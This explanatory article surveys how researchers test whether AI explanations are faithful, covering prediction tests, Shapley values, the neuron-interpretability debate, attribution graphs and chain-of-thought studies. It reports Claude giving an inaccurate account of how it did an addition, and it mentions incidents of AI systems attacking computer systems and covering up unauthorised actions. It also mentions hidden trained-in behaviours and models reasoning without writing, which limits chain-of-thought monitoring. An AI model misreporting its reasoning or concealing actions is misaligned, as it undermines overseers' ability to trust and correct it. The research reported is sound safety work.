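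The two scoring methods can rank explanations in opposite orders. Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, on the task with texts and statements and on multiple-choice common-sense questions. When an inserted word changed the answer, the model failed to mention it 29% of the time on the statements and 24% on the common-sense questions, so its common-sense explanations looked slightly more faithful. But they looked less faithful by the correlation, which was 0.41 for the statements and only 0.08 for the common-sense questions. The common-sense explanations tended to repeat much of the question, so a word's presence in them was a poor sign of its importance.

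Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that their method still only matches words. An illogical explanation can do well if it contains the right ones.

Omitting a factor is also a different fault from giving a false reason. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this point about a version of the insertion test in which researchers plant a hint in the prompt. An explanation is a compressed account, so it may omit the hint and still contain enough detail for an observer to predict the model's answer.

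### Predicting the answers to altered questions

If an explanation gives the reasons for a decision, reading it should help someone predict what the system will do in similar cases. Researchers can test whether it does, and they call this property counterfactual simulatability. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 18 language models, including the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, then among the most capable available.

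Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answers. A second model received a question, the first model's answer and a slightly altered question. It predicted how the first model would answer the altered question, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then put the altered question to the first model to see which predictions were right.

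Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Except in the moral dilemmas, which have a different structure, the altered question described another real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Using real cases avoids the medically impossible patients that artificial edits can create. They averaged the results over five predictors.

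Their measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 82% of the time with them. The NSG is (0.82 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.12 ÷ 0.30 = 0.40, or 40%. Errors fall from 30 to 18 per 100 predictions. The reduction of 12 is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected 15 errors and caused 3 new ones. A predictor that improves from 90% to 94% also has an NSG of 40%, because it makes 4 fewer errors out of an original 10. If explanations reduced accuracy from 70% to 64%, the NSG would be −20%.

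All 18 models produced explanations that helped on average. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Of the 18 models, Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, had the lowest NSG, but Gemma 3 4B, also small, had the highest. NSG rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models. The Qwen 3 models' explanations to the user helped predictors more than their chains of thought did, even though the chains of thought were about five times as long.

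Even a perfect explanation could not have scored 100%, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues asked two of the models each question many times and estimated that the highest possible score was 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

The NSG differed widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse (Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%). Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer at rates from about 6% to 15%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a vehicle continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures.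 When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

### Explanations from other models

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. They replaced each explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. They used the top three models in each family.

| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
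|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged access, a model's ability to learn things about itself that an outside observer could not. Other researchers have failed to find such access in similar experiments.

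In one case, a model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour than another model's explanation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude listed the low salary, entry-level job, age and education. When the question was changed to give the employee more education and a longer time at the company, the two models disagreed. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's new answer when they read that model's explanation, and got it wrong when they read the other model's.

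Such cases seem to be the exception. An explanation by a model that took no part in the decision gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The models may often decide for similar reasons, so one model's explanation would also be roughly true of another. Or the explanations may mostly contain general guidance about the task, such as which symptoms suggest heart disease. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

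### How much the reader matters

Explanations also reduced a bias in this study's predictors. When the first model's answer stayed the same, predictors without explanations wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases, compared with 12% to 20% for predictors with explanations. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit, which it is for anyone who needs good predictions. But part of the gain could come from explanations making predictors less likely to expect a change, which an explanation can do without giving the right reason.

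Stronger predictors gained less. Qwen 3 32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference remains after dividing by the room for improvement, which gives an NSG of 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini. The score therefore depends on the predictor as well as the explanation.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with people as well as models. Three language models answered yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained their answers. Hong and Roth altered the questions in seven ways, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym, changing "all" to "some", or asking a language model to write a new version.

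Two models acted as judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The gains were similar whether the explanation was a chain of thought or a justification written after the answer.

The human part of the study used 50 of the original questions, with explanations by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Its 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers first without the explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5% by Mayne and colleagues' formula. With 700 predictions in each phase, that is 14 more correct predictions. Hong and Roth call this improvement modest and uneven, and acknowledge that the sample is too small to measure small effects well. Yet the participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

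The participants' notes help to explain this. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that applied to the new question. They made no difference when the participant would have guessed right anyway, or when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not covered. Sometimes they misled participants. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work dangerous.

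Model judges are a poor substitute for people here. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Mayne and colleagues used only models as predictors, so their results do not show that human readers would benefit as much.

The gains do not extend to every kind of behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues searched conversations, most of them real, for unexpected behaviour by language models, and ran experiments to find its causes. They then trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using the findings as examples. On new cases, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong. Odd behaviour in open conversation is probably harder to explain than a yes-or-no decision about a patient with a dozen listed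 features.

### Why sound tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that reasonable measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In their example, a model has four input features and gives its answer a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

They compare three explanations, A, B and C. Each assigns every feature an importance number and cites the two features with the highest numbers. Besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they measure infidelity, the average squared gap between the importance numbers and the actual falls in the score. Explanation A's numbers are 12, 3, 2 and 1, which equal the actual falls, so its infidelity is 0. Explanation B's numbers are 2, 4, 3 and 1, so its infidelity is (10² + 1² + 1² + 0²) ÷ 4 = 25.5.

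| Explanation | Features cited | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one measure, and the calculations are all correct. The measures disagree because the features work in combination. Removing feature 1 lowers the score most when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1 out of 20, while features 3 and 4 alone give 6.

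Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be faithful, or accurate, is incomplete. A list of features could mean that the answer depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. Testing the explanation requires knowing which meaning is intended, and the list alone doesn't show this.

The choice can affect what a bank tells an applicant. Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed a way to select the reasons US lenders must give for refusing credit. It compares the applicant with an approved applicant and divides the difference in their risk scores among the factors, splitting any joint effect between the factors that produce it. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add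 2.5, each independently.

The method assigns 2 to each of the joint factors, so a letter with room for two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But correcting either joint factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would assign no effect to either factor under an *or* rule, because the other factor would keep the score the same.

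Anyone who claims that an explanation is faithful needs to state what was changed for comparison, what it was changed to, and what result would count against the explanation. For example, a bank could say that the decision would have been different if the applicant's debt had matched that of someone who only just qualified. Shanklin and colleagues think an applicant near the approval line is a better comparison than one with an excellent record, because the rejection letter is meant to show where the application fell short.

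Prediction tests need the same detail. When Mayne and colleagues allowed more features to differ between the original and altered questions, the NSG fell. Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that helps a predictor in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). Training raised the predictor's score by 35 points on questions altered to remove a planted hint, but by only 2 points on more varied questions. The two scores are calculated differently, but a reader who saw only the 35-point gain would expect far too much of the method.

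### Whether prediction reveals the operative reason

One objection to prediction tests is that an explanation can improve predictions without giving the real reason. In an extreme case, a model could give no reasons and just list how it would answer each altered question. If the list were correct, a predictor could use it to score 100%. The list would then earn an NSG of 1, which Mayne and colleagues describe as "perfectly faithful".

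A more realistic case is the bank's letter that gave debt as the reason for a refusal based on postcode. If debt and postcode usually went together, that explanation would predict most decisions well. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues similarly that a scientific model may behave exactly like a natural phenomenon and still have a different structure, so even a faithful explanation of the model may be false of the phenomenon.

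The opposite error is also possible. A true explanation does not raise NSG if the predictor would have been right without it, as some of Hong and Roth's participants were. An NSG of zero therefore does not prove that an explanation is false. Hong and Roth say that their results do not show that self-explanations are faithful.

The objection is strong against an average score but weaker against a test designed to separate rival reasons. One debt-free applicant from the bad postcode tests the bank's letter better than a thousand applicants among whom those with debt are also those from the bad postcode.

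Karvonen and colleagues studied an error that Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, made when explaining a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code multiplies a random fraction by a value called "max", rounds down and adds a value called "min". With 10 for "max" and 2 for "min", it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The researchers suspected that the names caused the error, since "max" suggests an upper limit. When they renamed the values "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. They also removed the surrounding code to test whether it was the cause, and the error remained.

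This experiment gives good evidence that the names made a difference, without relying on the model's own account. It does not show how the names had their effect, so Karvonen and colleagues treat an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not about the computation behind it. Two networks could make the same mistake with "max" and "min", and stop making it with "a" and "b", through different internal steps. To tell such networks apart, researchers have to examine or change the activations inside them as well as the text they receive.

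## Recovering reasons from inside a neural network

The numbers inside a neural network are hard to read as reasons because no person chose them. MYCIN's programmers entered each rule themselves. But according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the builders of a neural network specify how it learns but not what it learns.

### Why training leaves no list of reasons

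Suppose the bank trains a network on its past loan applications. The weights start out random. The training program feeds in an application, compares the network's score with the bank's decision, and calculates for every weight whether a slight increase or decrease would have brought the two closer. It adjusts each weight slightly in that direction and goes on to the next application. After enough rounds, the scores match the old decisions well.

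This procedure does not require a rule about debt. The program measures only the error, and making the network's rules explicit would not reduce it. If postcodes happen to predict the old decisions, many small adjustments will make the score depend on postcode, but no entry will be labelled "postcode".

Many neurons also contribute to a single decision at once, each computing one of the numbers in its layer's activation. Every neuron in the first layer of a simple loan network receives the debt, the income and the postcode, each multiplied by a different weight. One neuron might respond to high debt in certain postcodes, another to low income among young applicants, and a third to a combination that has no name. The next layer mixes their outputs again, and some of these raise the score while others lower it. MYCIN could display the rule that had led to a conclusion, but a network may have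 no single component that explains its decision.

Reading the weights as a programmer reads code can also mislead, because some weights link two components of a network but are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study such weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. A large weight of this kind makes it look as though one component acts on the other, yet the two may never be active together on real text. Earlier research at Anthropic, where all three work, found that many of the links between components of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of pieces of text. Some of the apparent reasons in the weights therefore never operate, and finding those that do means following a particular input through the network.

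### Sharing out a score among the inputs

An analyst can also use feature attribution to estimate how much each input contributed to the score, without looking inside the network. Many of the methods use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide winnings among players who earned them together. For a loan, the input features take the place of the players, and the change in the score is divided among them.

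A network might give an approval score of 0.5 when the analyst supplies neither the applicant's income nor their debt, 0.6 with income only, 0.2 with debt only and 0.1 with both. (In practice, analysts usually replace missing values with those from other applicants.) Together, the two features lower the score by 0.4. To find their Shapley values, the analyst adds them one at a time in each possible order and averages each feature's effect on the score.

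| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 | 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | −0.4 |

The two values add up to −0.4, the whole change in the score, which is a large part of the method's appeal. But income gets 0 even though it changed the score both times. It raised the score by 0.1 by itself and lowered it by 0.1 when combined with the debt figure. A loan officer who read the 0 as "income played no part" would be wrong about this applicant, whose score would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 if the bank left income out.

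The averaging also hides how the features combine. In the loan example, we can count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. Under the *and* rule, adding high debt to an otherwise good application changes nothing, while adding it to one that already has a low income changes the result from 0 to 1, so the average effect is 0.5. Under the *or* rule, the two effects are 1 and 0, and the average is the same. Low income also gets 0.5 under both rules. An applicant who receives these numbers can't tell whether paying off the debt would be enough to get the loan.

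A Shapley value therefore correctly measures an input's average influence, but it does not show whether the network used the income as a sign of ability to repay, as a clue to the applicant's age, or in some other way that depended on the debt. To find that out, an analyst has to look at what the network computes between the input and the score.

### Whether a neuron stands for one thing

Neurons are the obvious units to examine. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers who inspected them one by one in the mid-2010s found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Others seemed to serve several unrelated functions. The most famous of these, in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

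Some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which many researchers came to explain by superposition. On this hypothesis, a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. If that is right, a neuron's strong response does little to explain why the network did what it did.

The usual remedy has been a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. The patterns, which researchers also call features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. They are internal to the network, unlike input features such as debt. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards the autoencoder only for rebuilding the activation accurately, so it would do just as well with patterns that no one could read.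 A person or another model has to label each pattern afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and the label may describe something that merely tends to occur alongside what the pattern responds to.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed the need for all this in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped to find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks that the field, Cammarata included, misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, the essay argues that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both. The original InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in network design, without changing its size or training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in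 that layer easy to interpret.

The main figure for language models comes from Qwen3-32B, whose weights anyone can download. Cammarata counts the positive and negative directions of each neuron's output, called poles, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

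The essay argues that many neurons seem to detect unrelated things because what they detect expanded during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well conclude that it detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says that the 90% depends on where one sets the thresholds. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that counts as one job or three is partly a matter of taste. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more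 than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the essay by a team that includes Cammarata, reported more systematic measurements on a newer Qwen model. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong outputs with ones simulated from its description. The simulated outputs reversed 73% of the damage done by switching the neuron off, counting only the damage that a simulation could reverse. The team accepts that some neurons do have unrelated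 functions.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published through Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as at what activates them. One neuron in the model Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", which an automated description of what activates the neuron had not mentioned. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at once* about 1% of the time or less. That is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron that rarely contributes unrelated concepts at once could still contribute them on different occasions.

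Together, the November results make it hard to argue that single neurons are usually meaningless. It is less clear how far this helps anyone recover a reason, because a model uses so many neurons at a time. The Goodfire team had found that switching off the weakest 92% of outputs in the part of the model it studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 models at the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each piece of text and the largest only 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 286,000 of them, compared with about 14,000 for the smallest.

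This helps explain how Cammarata and Hilton could both be roughly right. Someone might have an accurate label for nearly every neuron in a model and still have little idea what 286,000 of them do together. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

### Following one answer through the network

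Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) developed the attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which others as a model produced a particular answer to a prompt.

The team first builds a replacement model, a copy of the original with some parts swapped for more readable ones. Each layer of a language model contains an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and neurons, which process the information at each position. A cross-layer transcoder replaces the neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the neurons' output instead of reconstructing their input. At each layer, the transcoder reads the input to the neurons and predicts the output of that layer and all later ones, as Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes.

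Because the predictions are imperfect, the researchers measure the errors for each prompt and add them back in, so that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original. The graph shows these errors as unexplained contributions.

The team then builds the graph by running the prompt and calculating how much each active feature contributed to every later one and to the answer. They drop the weak links, label the remaining features and group similar ones.

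In the standard example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is prompted for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answers "Austin". It could produce this answer in two ways. Dallas and Austin might have appeared together so often in its training text that the model links them directly. Or it might first identify the state as Texas, then retrieve its capital. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also shows a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

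Šekrst and Geld say that the graph is only a hypothesis up to this point. The last step is to intervene on the original model. The researchers suppress the Texas features while the model processes the question and substitute California features. The model then answers "Sacramento".

The researchers left the question alone and changed only the middle step, so the change in the answer shows that the model was using that step. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the question would have been much weaker evidence, because the answer would have become "Sacramento" whether or not the model used the middle step.

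The same team applied the method to a medical question, in an example that *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and the model has to choose what to ask about next. It suggests visual disturbances. The links in the graph run from the symptoms to that suggestion through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt does not mention. If the model were only echoing medical text, the links should run there directly. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the bile duct or gallbladder trouble that was its other candidate diagnosis.

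This comes close to meeting the working definition of explainability. The researchers showed, without asking the model, that the suspected preeclampsia affected its output. For the bank, the equivalent would be a graph in which the refusal runs through features for the postcode, followed by a test in which suppressing those features gets the loan approved.

### An addition that the model explains wrongly

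Attribution graphs can also contradict a model's statements about itself. The Anthropic team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, which it did correctly. The graph showed two main paths working in parallel. One estimated the total at around 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, and had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

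When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

As with the bank's letter about debt, the schoolbook method justifies the answer, since it gives 95, but the model did not use it. The team suggested that Claude had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had separately learned to do addition by whatever method reduced its errors in training.

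The behavioural tests described earlier would have trouble catching this. Anyone who believed Claude's explanation would correctly predict that it adds 47 and 38 to get 85, because both methods give the right answer. Even a mistake might not expose the difference, since someone who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 gets 85, and so does a model whose rough estimate is ten too low.

The false explanation does no harm to a user who needs only the total, but it matters more as evidence about explanations in general. The model gave a fluent, standard and mathematically valid account of a procedure it had not followed, even though nobody had given it any reason to mislead.

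### How much a graph proves

The graph describes the replacement model. Šekrst and Geld compare this with the use of laboratory animals in biology, where researchers study a manageable stand-in and assume that the findings carry over. Researchers judge a transcoder by how well its outputs match the original's, but different mechanisms can produce matching outputs, so the transcoder may not work the way the original does. The intervention reduces this doubt because the original model itself answered "Sacramento". Some doubt remains because the features that the researchers changed came from the transcoder.

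Some graphs are also likely to be wrong because a cross-layer transcoder can write directly from an early layer to a late one. It could represent the Dallas question with one early feature for "Dallas and capital" that leads straight to "Austin", leaving out Texas. This version would still match the outputs and would use fewer features, which training rewards. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this fault in a small artificial network whose workings the researchers knew. The usual rewards for using few features encouraged the transcoder to turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. In preliminary evidence from real language models, transcoders that cover one layer and transcoders that cover many sometimes give sharply different pictures of the same behaviour. Skipping steps would make a model's reasoning look shallower than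 it is, so this fault is unlikely to have produced the Texas step.

A harder problem arises when several explanations fit equally well. Suppose a fraud check flags an application when exactly one of two documents shows a new address. A network could detect "at least one new address" and cancel the flag when it also detects "both new". Or it could have one detector for each kind of mismatch and raise the flag if either responds. Both designs flag the same applications. Researchers call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence, and mechanistic explanations often are not. Maxime Meloux, Maxime Peyrard and others had earlier searched exhaustively through the possible explanations of very small networks. They found that several circuits could each reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation.

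*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Analysis methods common at the time found brain activity that predicted the emotional situations, because they did not correct for running many statistical tests at once. The equivalent in AI is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and so has no reasons to find. Feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods have produced plausible explanations of such networks. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against a stated alternative.

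The Dallas result holds up fairly well by this standard because it was tested against a stated alternative. If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, swapping Texas for California should not have produced "Sacramento". The claim is also modest, since a step involving Texas could make a difference in many circuits that differ in their details. A claim to have found *the* algorithm behind an answer needs much more support.

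The method is also laborious. The Anthropic team reported in 2025 that understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words could take a few hours, and that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers a single prompt, whereas one MYCIN rule applied to every patient who met its conditions. Šekrst and Geld contrast this effort with the scale of commercial models, which have millions of internal features and run billions of times a day. They conclude that explanation by intervention is sound in principle but does not scale.

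The original graphs also did not show why the attention part of the model had moved information from one position in the text to another, only that it had. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly fills this gap by explaining attention in terms of the features at the two positions.

### What has improved in 2026

According to the interpretability site Neuronpedia, several groups have since rebuilt the method for models that anyone can download, so using it no longer requires access to Anthropic's own models. In 2026, researchers also tried to fix two of the method's weaknesses.

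Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described about as compactly with its own neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. This let them trace circuits through the neurons themselves, without a replacement model built from transcoders. On Llama 3.1 8B they found much the same two steps for the Dallas question as Anthropic had found in Claude. Because both the model and the method were different, this supports the Texas step better than another transcoder graph would have. Working with neurons doesn't solve the problem of identifiability, though, because more than one explanation can still fit the same neurons.

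Interpreting these graphs also takes a lot of work. People had interpreted all of the Dallas graphs by hand, and *ADAG* (2026) automates the job. It groups the components of a graph by what feeds into them and what they feed into, then has a language model describe each group. It can test a description by how well it predicts those connections. Some of the automated labels are much less reliable than others. In the Dallas circuit, descriptions of the Texas group scored at least 0.87 on every measure, whether a person or a model had written them. For the group that promotes the word "Austin", no description scored above 0.67.

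*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that doesn't use a graph, called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in an activation at a given layer would affect the words the model later produces. Averaging these estimates over many positions in many texts gives a fixed formula that turns any activation at that layer into a list of words the model is ready to use. In the Dallas question, an analyst would hope to see "Texas" on the list before "Austin" appeared.

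Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens. Some positions in a text give very noisy estimates, which distort the average, so the new lens sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests it picked up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, although they ask readers to treat the result like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. A lens is far quicker to use than a graph, but its list shows what the model is ready to output, and only an intervention can show whether any of it affected the answer. The same is true of natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in whole sentences.

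Some evidence suggests that single neurons can also be useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to look for behaviours that someone had trained into a model and hidden. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model could help an auditor find the behaviour. A regulator would need this kind of help with the bank's postcode rule. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained for the purpose.

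The field's ambition has changed at the same time. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into readable parts and describing how those parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes investigating incidents, some of which involved AI systems attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up unauthorised actions. Such an investigation often depends on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation drove the decision. These are questions about operative reasons, and an investigator can make progress on them without understanding the whole network.

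Lindsey also says this work is urgent because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models become more capable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

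## Written reasoning as a record of how an answer was reached

Because a chain of thought is easy to read, researchers often accept it as an explanation. According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), about a quarter of the papers in one survey treated it as a way to make models interpretable. Among medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did. Whether researchers should trust the text as an explanation depends on the role it plays while the model is working.

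### How text can carry a computation

A language model passes information through a fixed number of layers, in one direction, each time it writes a piece of text. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the first layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory.

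Suppose the bank uses a language model, which writes that an applicant's three loans cost 1,170 euros a month in total, divides this by an income of 1,800 euros, and writes that the debt level is 65%. If the model needed the written total to do the division, the total is a stored step much like an entry in MYCIN's history tree.

A model may not have needed the reasoning it wrote before an answer, because it can settle on the answer first and then write reasons for it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points this out and tests for it by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking the model for its answer. If the model already gives its final answer when the text is cut halfway through, the second half probably had no effect on that answer.

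Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed the text instead of only shortening it. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model:

| Task | Model's normal accuracy | Wrong answers after altering one step |
|---|---|---|
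| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Jia and Mu altered numbers and operations in the school maths and inserted false claims in the other two tasks. But when they altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the answers were wrong. Task difficulty seems to matter much more than the kind of alteration.

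A model can recover from an altered step without ignoring its text. It still has the original question, so it may read the step, spot the mistake and correct it. Jia and Mu also tested a small reasoning model, one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Altered steps led it to fewer wrong answers, apparently because it had learned to check its work.

### What a model can do without writing

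The argument about working memory guarantees only that *some* of the reasoning appears in the text. Whatever fits within the layers can stay there.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measured how well models perform when they are prevented from writing any reasoning. It tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. The best models could do tasks that take a person roughly three minutes, with 50% reliability, and this length had doubled about every year since 2019. Noticing an applicant's postcode and rejecting them because of it takes a person much less than three minutes, so a model could do the same without writing it down.

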